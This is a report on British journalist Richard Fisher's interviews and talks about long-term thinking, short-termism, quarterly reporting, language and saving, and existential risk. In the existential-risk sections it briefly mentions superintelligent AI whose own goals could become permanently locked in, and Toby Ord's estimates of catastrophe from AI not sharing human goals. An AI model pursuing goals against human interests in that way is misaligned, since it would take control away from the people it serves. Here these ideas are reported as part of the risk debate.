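# Richard Fisher's interviews, podcasts and talks on long-term thinking

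## Who is Richard Fisher, and where has he spoken about long-term thinking?

Richard Fisher is a British science journalist, a senior editor at the online essay magazine Aeon and the author of *The Long View* (2023), a book about why modern societies struggle to think beyond the near future. In interviews, podcasts and festival talks since at least 2020, he has argued that people today should take future generations into account. He mainly criticizes short-termism, which means giving so much weight to the near future that one neglects later consequences. A typical case is a company that cuts its research budget to meet a quarterly profit target.

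Some of his hosts connect him with the debate in moral philosophy over longtermism, which developed within effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. In its weak form, longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority; the strong form makes it the top priority. Much of the case for it is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now. Longtermists therefore pay special attention to existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential, such as through a collapse that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers. Fisher reports on these ideas but does not call himself a longtermist. He prefers "long-minded", his own term for attending to past as well as future generations.

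### Career

Fisher trained as a geologist. According to Knight Science Journalism's *Meet Richard Fisher* (2020), he enjoyed reviewing DJ nights for a student website at Durham University more than working on his degree, and decided to try to make a living from writing. He left geology in 2002, took a postgraduate degree in magazine journalism at City University of London and became an editor at New Scientist. By early 2020 he had spent five years running BBC Future, a science, technology and health features site.

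Fisher still draws much of his material from geology. He told Ivan (2023), in *We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond*, that the limestone at Castleton in Derbyshire was once a warm, shallow tropical sea, and that he has felt small beside something so old throughout his career. At an online event in 2024, he traced this interest to his childhood. According to the organiser's summary, Long Now Boston's *Time-Blinkered* (2024), he collected rocks as a boy and remembered his father asking him to bring one home from each place he travelled.

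Fisher commissioned other people's work on long-term thinking before he began speaking about it regularly. In *Thinking long-term, vast and slow*, one contributor to the BBC Future season Deep Civilisation credits him with commissioning its essays. He then spent the 2019-20 academic year at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a Knight Science Journalism fellowship, which frees reporters and editors from daily work to study a subject. He wanted to know how short-termism had become so pervasive, and whether it is part of human nature or recent.

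His answer at the end of that year, in European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2020), was a bit of both. People can escape a short-term mindset because they can travel mentally in time, back to an early memory or forward to a sketch of their lives decades from now, but psychological habits and cultural pressures make this harder. Fisher calls the cultural pressures "temporal stresses", and his examples were capitalism's focus on short-term growth and the rise of populist politics. He said that people in the Middle Ages often saw time as a cycle of rulers and seasons. In the 1700s, European intellectuals began to imagine life centuries ahead and geologists grasped how old the Earth might be, but he said this wider view did not last.

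The research became *The Long View*, which the imprint Wildfire published on 30 March 2023, according to Long Now Boston's *Richard Fisher*. Its publisher, Headline, describes a tour that includes boardrooms in Japan, where some of the world's oldest companies are based, and European laboratories whose staff look after experiments designed to outlast them. When the book came out, Fisher wrote for the Intergenerational Foundation, a British charity, that besides MIT, another origin of the book was the birth of his daughter Grace, who could live to see the twenty-second century.

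Fisher's website lists his current main job as senior editor at Aeon, where he commissions long essays from academics and experienced writers. He is also an honorary professor at University College London, where he teaches digital skills and science journalism to master's students. The site also lists two further fellowships, one on climate at Ohio University in 2022 and one at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole in 2026.

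Fisher probably left the BBC between August 2024 and May 2025. Publicity for his spring 2024 events and a podcast description that August still introduced him as a BBC journalist. In May 2025 he congratulated "my colleagues" at Psyche, Aeon's sister magazine, on relaunching their site. Speaker biographies are often out of date, so he may have left earlier.

### What different hosts drew from him

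Two text interviews, three years apart, best show how much the interviewer's questions shape what Fisher talks about. The European Science-Media Hub, a European Parliament project, asked him about science, climate journalism and systems thinking. Alina Ivan interviewed him for The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, and asked about geology, grief, mental biases and language.

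In both he warned that targets distort behaviour. For the European Science-Media Hub, he cited Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and advised care with the metrics for judging success in science. For Ivan, he used the example of New York taxi drivers, who get fares quickly on rainy days, soon earn the sum they aim for and go home early. This is one reason why cabs are hard to find in the rain.

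His complaint about the news shifted in the same way. In 2020 he said that much of the media is structurally unprepared for a story as slow as climate change. Adding one more item to a bulletin about the past 24 hours would not fix that; news organisations have to invest in different kinds of journalism and give reporters a reason to write about the deep past and the further future. In 2023 he talked about his own media diet, and about once looking at a BBC News page from ten years earlier to see how many of its stories had mattered. Someone who read only the 2023 interview could miss his interest in reforming institutions, which is clear in the 2020 one, and conclude that the long view is mostly a matter of personal habit, although he also discussed quarterly reporting in 2023.

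Only Ivan asked whether long-term thinking is therapeutic. Fisher replied that he is not a mental health expert and could speak only from experience, then described the death of his father and the stillbirth of his son midway through writing the book. In the operating theatre, he and his wife talked about happy memories and looked ahead to a better time. He also granted that people sometimes need to be "present minded", a qualification that the publicity for his talks leaves out.

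The podcasts are harder to compare because the text that accompanies them is mostly the host's description, but these descriptions differ a good deal. Bethany Brookshire's Science for the People started with climate change and the difficulty of getting people to act when the benefits fall mostly to the future. It then presented the long view as a way of learning to care about the people who will live then. Rohit Bhargava's Non-Obvious Show, in the episode *How to Transform the Way You See Time* (2024), covered short-termism in business and consumerism, along with science fiction and "existential hope", the possibility of a radical turn for the better.

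Ivan Wise's programme Better Known has a fixed format in which the guest picks six things that deserve more attention, and *Richard Fisher* (2023) lists his choices:

- Kent Cochrane, a Canadian whose brain injury took away his memories of his own past and his ability to picture his future
- Hutton's Unconformity, a meeting of rock layers that helped the geologist James Hutton to see how old the Earth is
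- the Future Library in Oslo, whose books nobody may read until 2114
- the sublime
- Google Earth View, a collection of satellite images
- the U-shaped happiness curve, the finding that contentment tends to dip in middle age and then recover

This is the most direct evidence in the record of what interests him when he chooses the topic himself. It includes nothing about politics or business.

Policy took up much more of Fisher's conversation with Luke Robert Mason, *The Long View w/ Richard Fisher* (FUTURES Podcast, 2023). According to the timed notes, about twelve of the episode's 41 minutes covered the role of policy, nearly nine covered the influence of religion on people's sense of time, and 23 seconds covered new psychological habits. His conversation with Xavier Bonilla, *Longtermism and Our Future* (Converging Dialogues, 2023), is the longest of these at 100 minutes. Its description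 mentions capitalism, politics, the evolution of foresight, climate change and deep time (the timescales of geology and the cosmos).

The online magazine Reasons to be Cheerful, which looks for solutions to social problems, chose encouraging examples. Its introduction, which Pam (2023) reposted in *We Can Start Thinking in Centuries*, mentions the architects who began Wells Cathedral in 1175 knowing they would not live to see it finished, and an experiment at an Australian laboratory that is still running about a century after it began.

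His live events covered more existential questions. At the Long Now Boston event, he appeared with Vincent Ialenti, the author of *Deep Time Reckoning* (2020). The moderator, George Gantz, asked how thinking about deep time helps people face their own deaths. Twelve days later, he spoke at the Guernsey Literary Festival. The advance notice, Channel Eye's *Richard Fisher* (2024), advertised "guidance, meaning and hope" as well as help with the century's most pressing problems.

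### The appearances and what survives of them

The table gives his main appearances in order of date, with the undated ones at the end.

| Date | Venue and host | Format | Subject | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 Feb 2020 | Knight Science Journalism, MIT | Profile by a student writer | His research on short-termism | Text with quotations |
| 12 June 2020 | European Science-Media Hub | Written interview | Short-termism, science, climate journalism | Full text |
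| 13 Apr 2023 | Converging Dialogues, Xavier Bonilla | Podcast, 100 min | History and politics of long-term thinking | Audio, description |
| 14 May 2023 | Better Known, Ivan Wise | Podcast, 28 min | Six things he thinks deserve attention | Audio, show notes |
| 7 June 2023 | The Psychologist, Alina Ivan | Magazine interview | Psychology of time, bereavement | Full text |
| By 2 July 2023 | Reasons to be Cheerful | Magazine interview | Causes of short-termism, and exceptions to it | Text |
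| 6 Sept 2023, released 11 Oct | FUTURES Podcast, Luke Robert Mason | Podcast, 41 min | Metaphors of time, religion, policy | Audio, timed notes |
| 21 Apr 2024 | Long Now Boston, George Gantz, with Vincent Ialenti | Online talk, 90 min | Deep time, media, mortality | Organiser's summary |
| 3 May 2024 | Guernsey Literary Festival, Jo Durrant | Live conversation, 1 hour | *The Long View* | Event listing |
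| 6 Aug 2024 | Non-Obvious Show, Rohit Bhargava | Podcast | Business, science fiction, existential hope | Audio, description |
| No date | Science for the People, Bethany Brookshire | Podcast | Climate change and care for future people | Audio, description |
| No date | Full Circle, Brussels | Talk | Thinking long-term in an age of instant gratification | Event description |
| No date | New Scientist podcast, Rowan Hooper | Podcast | Not stated | Entry on his website |
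| No date | Bloomberg Green Daily, Akshat Rathi | Interview | Not stated | Entry on his website |
| No date | ABC Future Tense, Australia | Radio programme | Not stated | Entry on his website |

Fisher also names Cheltenham, Edinburgh and Stratford among the literary festivals that have invited him, without dates or topics.

Fisher's own words appear in print in the three text interviews and in quotations in the MIT profile. For his other interviews and talks, the only written sources are other people's paraphrases or publicity. The Futures website has a place for a transcript, marked "Coming Soon".

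Descriptions of Fisher's talks and interviews can differ from what he says himself. According to the description of his Brussels talk at Full Circle, a members' club, he argues that the modern world has "taken away our abilities to think long-term". He made a milder claim to the European Science-Media Hub, saying that we still have the ability but that culture and psychology "nudge us to short-sightedness". The title and description of the Converging Dialogues episode use "longtermism" for long-term thinking of every kind, including in politics and evolution. In his article for the Intergenerational Foundation, Fisher uses "longtermists" only for a quantitatively minded group within a much larger field. The episode title could therefore wrongly suggest that he belongs to a school of thought from which he keeps some distance.

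Sometimes, though, a dramatic summary is accurate. According to the FUTURES Podcast summary, Fisher calls short-termism the greatest threat to civilisation, and an article he wrote on the subject for the BBC had almost the same phrase in its headline. The Long Now Boston summary is harder to attribute because it often runs the two guests' views together. For example, it includes the idea that people who feel connected to past and future worry less about their own deaths, but it is unclear whether this comes from Fisher, Ialenti or the writer of the summary.

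The latest dated appearance in the table is from August 2024, before or around the time he joined Aeon. He may still speak about long-term thinking, since his website offers him as a speaker on the subject, but its list of interviews has no dates, so it is unclear whether he does so less often now. The pictures and links he posted on the social network Bluesky between November 2024 and September 2025 were mostly about other things, such as sinkholes, brain injuries and an ultrarunner, though these posts are weak evidence of what he talks about on stage.

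## Why does he say the living should consider future generations?

Fisher makes his case in pieces across interviews and articles, usually starting with his own family. His daughter, born in 2013, will be 86 when 2100 arrives if she lives that long, a thought that he told Ivan "blew my mind". On this view, the people of the next century include children who are already at school, so they are not hypothetical.

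In *How to do mental time travel*, a guide he wrote for Psyche in about 2024, Fisher extends the point to everyone's children. He gives an estimate of 135 million births worldwide in 2024 and almost 11 billion more before 2100. Children born in 2024 will turn 76 in 2100, so it is safe to say that many of them will see it, even without the medical progress he hopes for. According to his website, *Richard Fisher*, millions of people from the next century are walking among us, "but they're not time travellers". He also made an animated film on this theme for the BBC.

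Fisher next argues that future generations will be our kin and neighbours. He told Ivan that "our grandchildren could live in the same country or neighbourhood". He suggests counting in generations, since someone born in the 1980s, as he was, is only about seven generations from Charles Dickens and 17 from Shakespeare. In 2020 he was asking what we owe to "strangers living in the future", but he later wrote in his article for the Intergenerational Foundation that future generations "cease to be strangers" once people think of their ancestry as a chain running both ways.

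However, family ties become a weaker reason to consider future generations after about 2200, when the grandchildren of Fisher's daughter might be alive. They are a reason to consider other people's descendants only for someone who already cares about other people's children.

Over longer periods, Fisher's argument relies more on inheritance. He asks readers what their grandparents' generation did that makes their own way of life possible, such as fighting in wars or making medical discoveries. He thinks people who have received so much should try to be good ancestors in turn. But people also pass on harm. In his interview with the European Science-Media Hub, he called plastics in the ocean, emissions in the atmosphere and nuclear waste in the ground "malignant heirlooms". He said he was "still wrestling with" how far people today are morally responsible for them.

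In the Psyche guide, Fisher writes that he cannot know what the people of tomorrow will want, so the best legacy he can leave them is choice. On this account, climate change and the extinction of species are wrong because they close off options for those who come later. This gives the living a goal but leaves open how much they must give up for it.

### The argument from numbers

In Guernsey in May 2024, Fisher also pointed to how many people could live in the future. Bailiwick Express, a Channel Islands news site, paraphrased him as saying that if humanity survives another million years, trillions of people will be alive, far more than have ever existed. He must have meant trillions in total. If the number of births per year stayed the same as today and people lived for 75 years, only about ten billion would be alive at any one time.

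The Population Reference Bureau, an American demographic institute, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever lived. The table compares that estimate with how many people would be born over a million years at different numbers of births a year.

| Births a year | Births in a million years | Compared with everyone who has ever lived |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million (2024 level) | 135 trillion | About 1,150 times as many |
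| 13.5 million | 13.5 trillion | About 115 times as many |
| 1.35 million | 1.35 trillion | About 12 times as many |
| 117,000 | 117 billion | The same |

So the claim holds even if births fall by 98 percent and stay there. If births stayed at their 2024 level, future people would outnumber past people after about 870 years. The claim depends mainly on how long humanity survives, which nobody can reliably estimate.

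The numbers also don't show that people alive today can do anything useful for someone born 500,000 years from now. Unlike some longtermists, Fisher does not rest his case on them. He wrote for the Intergenerational Foundation that long-mindedness is "broader than a calculation about the hypothetical unborn", and he warns in the Psyche guide that statistics about the future rarely make people care.

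### What gets in the way

Fisher's remarks on bereavement suggest that he does not see attention to the present as a fault in itself. In a crisis, he told Ivan, "you need to be in the present for your loved ones". He objects to people focusing mainly on the present when there is no such crisis, and he gives cultural and psychological reasons why they do.

The cultural reasons for short-term thinking are the temporal stresses. In Guernsey, he named company reporting and the next election as the obvious ones. He does not claim to know which matters most. He told Ivan that some people blame the form of capitalism that took hold in the late twentieth century, while others blame technology.

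His most detailed example comes from the sociologist Robert Jackall's book *Moral Mazes* (1988), which describes managers "milking a plant". A new manager arrives at a factory with steep short-term targets, works the staff and machinery harder, hits the targets and wins a promotion. The next manager inherits unhappy workers and worn-out equipment. The problem comes as much from how quickly managers change jobs as from the targets, because they leave before the damage appears.

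Fisher's first psychological reason is salience bias, the habit of planning around whatever is loud, urgent and easy to notice. He says someone who reads only bad news on social media will think everything is getting worse and miss slow improvements such as the fall in global poverty. He also mentions present bias, a preference for a small reward now over a larger one later.

Psychological distance is a subtler problem. Fisher takes the idea from the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, whose construal level theory holds that people picture remote things more abstractly than near ones. People also think of time as if it were space, so the future comes to seem like a foreign land over the horizon. He told Ivan that he therefore avoids the words "far" and "distant" for the future. In his later Psyche guide, though, he still uses "distant" when he advises readers against "imagining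 the distant future in vague or statistical terms".

### Do quarterly reports make companies short-sighted?

Quarterly reporting is Fisher's usual example from business. He told Ivan that it began with the New York Stock Exchange in the 1920s and that data show company leaders invest less in research and infrastructure when they have to report to the market.

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) confirms this history. The exchange asked its listed firms in 1929 to commit to quarterly reports. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did not require them of all public companies until 1970.

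The same paper has good evidence for Fisher's claim about investment. Kraft and colleagues compared American firms that had to start reporting more often between 1950 and 1970 with firms whose schedule stayed the same. In the firms that had to report more often, investment in fixed assets such as plant and machinery fell by about 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets and stayed lower for at least five years.

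Productivity and sales growth also fell. If closer scrutiny had stopped managers from wasting money, productivity should have risen. The cuts came mainly in industries where investments take a long time to pay off. That fits the theory that outside investors cannot tell whether a weak quarter was caused by a slow but sound project or by bad management. A manager who worries about the share price therefore avoids the project. The data were not good enough to test research spending, so this study supports only the infrastructure part of Fisher's claim.

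British evidence points the other way. From 2007 the UK made listed companies publish statements between their half-yearly reports, and in 2014 it dropped the rule. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019), in *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, compared companies that had to start publishing these statements with companies that already did. They found virtually no effect on investment, including research spending, when the rule began or when it ended. By October 2016 only 9 percent of the companies had gone back to reporting less often.

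The mildness of the British rule may partly explain the difference. It asked for a description of the company's position, and Kraft and colleagues note that 94 percent of the firms it forced to report gave no quarterly sales and earnings figures. Managers at those firms did not have to hit a published number. Still, Nallareddy and colleagues found no effect even among firms that did publish figures. They also point out that American capital markets have changed a great deal since the 1970s. There are now activist hedge funds, chief executives have shorter tenures, and investors hold shares for less than a year on average.

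Compulsory quarterly accounts probably reduced long-term investment in mid-century America, but it is much less clear that scrapping them now would restore it. Fisher is too confident when he says "data shows". He also leaves out the benefits of frequent reporting. Nallareddy and colleagues cite research in which it cut firms' cost of capital by more than 0.6 percentage points.

The United States may soon provide a new test. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one half-yearly report instead of their quarterly ones. Baker McKenzie's *SEC proposes optional semiannual reporting* (2026) explains that the new Form 10-S would ask for much the same information as the quarterly form but cover six months, and that companies would still file an annual report. The rule was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors,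 and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported four Wharton professors' view that the SEC had overstated the rule's benefits and understated its harms. The SEC had not announced a timetable for final action, according to Pett's *10-Q rarely breaks earnings news so why keep it*.

FCLTGlobal, a research organisation that Fisher recommends in the Psyche guide, supports the change as "a meaningful step toward reducing structural short-termism". The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (CCMR, 2026) reviewed the research and recommended keeping quarterly reports, because short-termism probably has many causes that the change may not address. *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), from the campaign group Keep It Quarterly, counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99 percent of them opposed.

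Even if the SEC adopts the rule, the pressure Fisher describes might not ease much. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Unveils Plan to Let Companies Move to Semiannual Reports* (2026) notes that companies might keep announcing earnings every quarter, and that most British companies continued their extra reports when they no longer had to.

### Does grammar affect saving?

Ivan asked Fisher whether some languages make it easier to think about the future. Fisher said there was "some tentative evidence" and described two studies.

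Chen (2013), in *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, compared languages by how they treat the future. English speakers have to say "it will rain tomorrow", while German speakers can use the present tense, the equivalent of "tomorrow it rains". Chen found that speakers of languages like German save more, retire with more wealth and smoke less, even compared with similar households in the same country. One explanation he proposed is that a compulsory future tense makes the future feel further away.

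But languages are not independent of one another. German and Dutch have a common ancestor, and their speakers may share habits of thrift for the same historical reasons they share grammar. Chen himself worked on a reanalysis that addressed this, *Future Tense and Economic Decisions* (Roberts, Winters and Chen, 2015). It found that the link between grammar and thrift generally weakened after accounting for related languages. The link survived a number of tests but was not statistically significant under the strictest ones. The paper recommended experiments over more big surveys.

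The second study Fisher mentions is an experiment of this kind. The interview places it in "Murano", an island near Venice, but it took place in Merano, in the Italian Alps, where about half the people speak German and half Italian. In *The Effect of Language on Economic Behavior*, Sutter, Angerer and colleagues (2015) offered primary school children two tokens straight away or three, four or five in four weeks. The children could exchange the tokens for small presents. German speakers were about 46 percent more likely to wait than Italian speakers. The published version, *Language group differences in time preferences* (Sutter, Angerer and colleagues, 2018), reports a gap of about 16 percentage points among 1,154 children.

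Fisher was wrong when he told Ivan that the two groups go to the same schools. Merano's schools teach in either German or Italian, and the language groups also have their own newspapers, television channels and football clubs. Culture could therefore explain the result, though Sutter and colleagues think that unlikely, partly because of a survey of the town's residents. They also found that children whose parents speak both languages were between the two groups in patience, but we would expect the same if patience came from family culture.

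More direct tests have given conflicting results. Ayres, Kricheli Katz and Regev (2023), in *Languages and future-oriented economic behavior*, put the same questions about payments to similar people in different languages and found different levels of patience, which supports Chen. Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Language and economic behaviour*, measured how often individuals use the future tense. English speakers who used it more were more willing to wait for a reward, the opposite of Chen's prediction. They suggest that "will" conveys certainty more than distance. They also count at least eight experiments in which wording a choice in the present or future tense made no significant difference. "Tentative" was the right word in 2023, and the idea that the future tense makes the future feel more distant looks weaker now.

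### What he recommends

Fisher's remedies range from government posts to private exercises. In a talk in Guernsey, he praised Wales for appointing a commissioner to hold politicians to account for how their decisions affect people not yet born. The Bailiwick Express account of the talk gives no example of a decision the commissioner changed. He also mentioned rare companies that use a 300-year vision to attract patient investors. In the Psyche guide, he cites FCLTGlobal's research finding that organisations with long-term metrics thrive, though a thriving company can also look far ahead more easily.

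He recommends that news readers add slower sources to the daily headlines, mainly Our World in Data, a website of long-run statistics on subjects such as poverty and disease. He writes that reading only the daily news is like crossing a dark forest with a torch pointed at your feet. This is sensible advice for getting a more accurate picture of the world, but he offers no evidence that people who follow it make different decisions.

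He is also fond of projects that no single generation can finish. Residents of Wemding, Germany, are building a pyramid over 12 centuries by adding one concrete block every ten years, with the next due in September 2033. In Utrecht, a stonemason carves another letter of a poem into the street every Saturday. Such projects show that people can keep a commitment going after its founders have left. They are weaker evidence that taking part changes anyone, since those who turn up probably already like thinking long-term.

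Fisher offers the most research on mental time travel as a deliberate exercise. He suggests interviewing your future self, or picturing a child you know at their 90th birthday party, raising a toast to something you did. He cites the psychologist Hal Hershfield, who found that people set aside more money for retirement after seeing pictures of their own faces made to look older. Fisher himself has put his 2046 retirement and 2058 golden wedding in his diary, and says he is now more inclined to eat well and exercise.

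Those examples are about looking after oneself. He also describes an experiment on concern for other people. One group read data about climate change, and another read the same data plus the story of a woman living in a degraded environment in 2105, with sunburn and a rash from swimming in a polluted sea. The second group were more likely to pick up environmental brochures on their way out. Their behaviour changed, but taking a brochure requires no sacrifice. Fisher cites no study in which people who had imagined the future then accepted a sacrifice, such as a higher tax, for the people who will live in it.

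## How does he talk about existential risk?

Fisher made his boldest claim in a BBC essay of January 2019, where he wrote that researchers, artists, technologists and philosophers were "converging on the idea that short-termism may be the greatest threat" to the human species this century. The BBC's headline and the FUTURES Podcast summary both overstated this by leaving out the "may" and the attribution to other people.

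Fisher argues that short-termism is an indirect danger because it stops people from dealing with direct ones, such as pandemics and nuclear war. He borrows the phrase "temporal exhaustion" from the sociologist Elise Boulding, who wrote in 1978 that people who are mentally out of breath from dealing with the present have no energy left to imagine the future. He thinks this helps explain why climate change and inequality feel so hard to tackle.

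There is some evidence of this neglect. Fisher pointed out in 2020 that the UN Biological Weapons Convention, the global ban on such weapons, had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made a similar complaint in his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. He said spending on biological defence after Covid-19 was disappointing from the start in Britain and worse in the United States, though many people in biosecurity had expected governments to overspend for a while and then lose interest.

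Still, short-termism is a different kind of threat from a pandemic. If a government cuts its pandemic budget before an election and a virus then kills millions, both the virus and the short-termism caused the deaths, so it makes little sense to ask which was the greater threat. Doctors compare smoking with other causes of disease, such as a bad diet, not with lung cancer. Likewise, short-termism should be compared with other reasons why dangers go unaddressed, but Fisher does not make that comparison. Rivalry is one such reason, and it may matter as much. Ord worries that technology companies racing to build advanced AI will cut corners on safety, and a company can do that even if it understands the long-term danger.

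### Deep Civilisation and the Hay Festival panel

The 2019 essay opened Deep Civilisation, the BBC Future season that Fisher commissioned. The Long Now Foundation, a Californian organisation that promotes long-term thinking, quoted the season's aim of exploring "what really matters in the broader arc of human history".

Sandberg lists 14 essays, at least four of them by people who study catastrophes:

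- Luke Kemp, of the University of Cambridge, asked whether civilisation is on the road to collapse.
- Seth Baum, who runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explained why catastrophes can change humanity's course.
- Simon Beard, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote about the long search for a way to tell right from wrong.
- Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed the season with the greatest long-term threats.

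Most of the other essays were about subjects such as religion, art, democracy and the evolution of life, so extinction was only one of many themes. Sandberg's comment on the season was fairly hopeful. He found the deep future more disturbing than the deep past because it is "moving and indefinite", but thought this also gave people some freedom to shape it.

BBC Future also assembled a panel on short-termism at the 2019 Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales. Fisher wrote the accompanying article, *BBC Future at Hay Festival* (2019), but the journalist Linda Geddes hosted the discussion and he was not one of the three panellists. He was running BBC Future at the time, so he probably helped organise it.

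The philosopher Roman Krznaric told the audience that people treat the future like "a distant colonial outpost", where they dump nuclear waste and public debt. He compared the political exclusion of future generations with that of slaves and women in the past. Sophie Howe, then the future generations commissioner for Wales, explained a 2015 Welsh law that requires public bodies to show that their decisions meet today's needs without making it harder for future generations to meet theirs.

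The third panellist was Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He asked why medieval cathedral builders, who knew much less than we do about the past and future of the universe, started work that would outlast them. His answer was that they expected their descendants to live much as they did, whereas people today have "no idea" how even their own grandchildren will live.

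This complicates Fisher's diagnosis, because if fast change shortens people's horizons, then some short-termism is a reasonable response to not knowing what later generations will need. Removing quarterly targets or making the news calmer would not get rid of that short-termism.

### Is this the most influential time in history?

Fisher's fullest discussion of extinction is his September 2020 BBC article, *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that "we live during the hinge of history", meaning that people alive now may have an unusual power to shape everything that follows. In 2019 William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, examined the strongest version of this idea, that now is the most influential time ever. He defined influence as knowing that one can shape the far future and having the means to choose a different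 path. Hunter-gatherers were not influential by this definition, even though humanity would have ended if they had died out.

If we are living at the hinge of history, altruists have a strong reason to spend their money now on reducing existential risk. If the hinge is centuries away, it may be better to invest the money. MacAskill calculated that a fund growing at 5 percent a year would be about 17,000 times larger after 200 years. Fisher adds that societal collapse has often wiped out such funds.

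He reports four arguments in favour:

- Rees and Ord think this is a "time of perils", because people can now destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases and have not become wise enough to handle that power.
- Some researchers expect an artificial superintelligence this century. Its own goals, or those of whoever controls it, could then become permanent, which they call "lock-in".
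- Kemp says that climate change could push societies out of the narrow range of conditions in which farming developed, perhaps irreversibly.
- Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and early generations may find it easier to fix values that last.

The main argument against this view is that most people may not have been born yet. At this century's birth rate, about 6.75 trillion people would be born in the next 50,000 years, more than 62 times as many as have ever lived. MacAskill thinks it would be surprising if the most influential people of all happened to be alive today, especially as later generations may know more. He also suspects that bias makes present dangers look bigger than they are, and that people who already want more work on existential risk may favour arguments that support it. Fisher's example of an exaggerated danger is "grey goo", the runaway nanotechnology that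 someone in the 1980s might have thought was the greatest risk to humanity.

The argument from odds assumes that trillions of people will follow us, but if the time of perils is real, they may never be born. People who live early can also prevent everyone else from existing, which later generations cannot do. MacAskill accepts part of this objection. In *Are we living at the hinge of history*, he concludes that there are strong arguments for thinking this century might be unusually influential, though not strong enough to make the hinge claim likely.

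Fisher does not say who is right, but he writes that it could be "a good thing" if this is not the hinge, and he gives Kemp's reason. States have long used great threats to justify draconian measures, and some researchers have already argued that preventing catastrophe may require constant surveillance of everyone on Earth. Fisher concludes that people now have growing power over the lives of billions in the future, whether or not this is the most influential time. This is sensible, since a century can be very dangerous without being the most important ever, but it does not help anyone decide whether to spend money now or invest it for later.

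### Doomism and existential hope

When Fisher talks about the deep future, some people reply, "That's all very well, but we'll all be gone." In an excerpt from *The Long View* on the website Big Think, he warns that too much pessimism leads to "doomism", an outlook that "remains locked in the present, mired in apathy, helplessness or anger". Although doomism is about the future, it is close to short-termism, because someone who is sure the world will end has no reason to plan for what comes after.

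His first argument against it is practical. He grants that severe dangers lie ahead and that he does not know how things will turn out, but he would rather believe he can do something than nothing. This is a reason to act as if the outcome is open, but it does not make a good outcome any more likely.

Fisher also says that most of the scholars he has met who study the end of the world "are not doomist at all". They believe that long-term thinking can help to prevent catastrophe, and the prospect of a flourishing future often motivates them. He is well placed to say so because he has commissioned several of them. However, people who think catastrophe is inevitable are less likely to spend their careers trying to prevent it, so researchers in the field are probably more hopeful than their evidence alone would make them.

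His third argument is that past generations must have felt overwhelmed by war, inequality and injustice, yet things sometimes improved over several generations. This is a good answer to despair about poverty or prejudice but a weaker one to despair about extinction, because the societies that recovered had survivors who could try again.

Fisher counters doomism with existential hope. According to the Foresight Institute, which supports the development of powerful technologies, Ord co-wrote the paper that introduced the term. But hope may make people complacent. If they think a far better world may be coming, they might leave others to bring it about.

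Fisher says existential hope is about "preparing the ground" so that people don't miss chances for a better world, and that these improvements will come only if people commit to them. He calls this hope a duty that people owe to both their predecessors and their descendants. Defining hope this way rules out complacency, but it does not show that hopeful readers do more than frightened ones.

He is also vague about what the preparation involves. He describes a "deep civilization" in which businesses pursue ethical goals, politicians consider "all people and living creatures in all times", and journalists provide context instead of outrage. He does not say which dangers such a society would tackle first.

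### Where does the 1 in 6 figure come from?

In his article for the Intergenerational Foundation, Fisher lists the kinds of headlines he has seen about the year 2100. In one, humanity has "a 1 in 6 chance of extinction by the end of the ...". The others are about drowned cities, the loss of nearly half the planet's species, and automation that leaves people without jobs. He uses them to show how rarely anyone describes 2100 as worth celebrating, and he does not endorse the 1 in 6 estimate.

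The number comes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), but the headline misstates what it measures. Ord was estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next 100 years, a broader category than extinction. Fisher made the same mistake in 2020, when he wrote that Ord had put the odds of extinction this century "as high as one in six".

The total combines very different risks. Ord's best guesses were 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for climate change and nuclear war. AI therefore made up about 60% of the total, and climate change less than 1%.

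These guesses are now more than six years old. In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none had changed much, and that he had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, partly because the world was no longer on the worst path for emissions. He also thought the risk of nuclear catastrophe had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, and that the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

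In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, asked him whether his 1 in 10 estimate for AI had gone up or down, and he said, "I'm not sure." He was encouraged that the leading systems had learned from human writing, which contains a great deal about human values, but worried about the race between companies. In Metacast's *#131 Toby Ord* (November 2025), he called the case for AI risk "certainly less speculative now" than when he wrote the book, but still thought catastrophe might not happen.

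By July 2026, Toby Ord wanted a moratorium on superintelligence. The interview summary in Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, gives no new estimate of total risk, but it includes his point that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. The case for taking extinction seriously therefore does not depend on whether his estimate of 1 in 6 is right.

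The 1 in 6 is best read as one well-informed philosopher's judgement in 2020. Nobody can check such a figure the way they can check a weather forecast, by counting how often it rained on days with a 1 in 6 chance. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) makes fun of the habit of inventing a number when a question has too many parts to think through.

### Does he talk about AI?

Fisher talks about AI much less than about climate change. Climate change was one of his two examples of a neglected problem in the 2019 essay, and he mentioned it first in his introduction to the Hay panel, before poverty and the overuse of antibiotics. In 2020, when he was at MIT, he used it as his example when he said that society had not worked out "how much sacrifice we are willing to bear" for future generations. It also comes up in his European Science-Media Hub interview, his Psyche guide and the descriptions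 of two of his podcasts.

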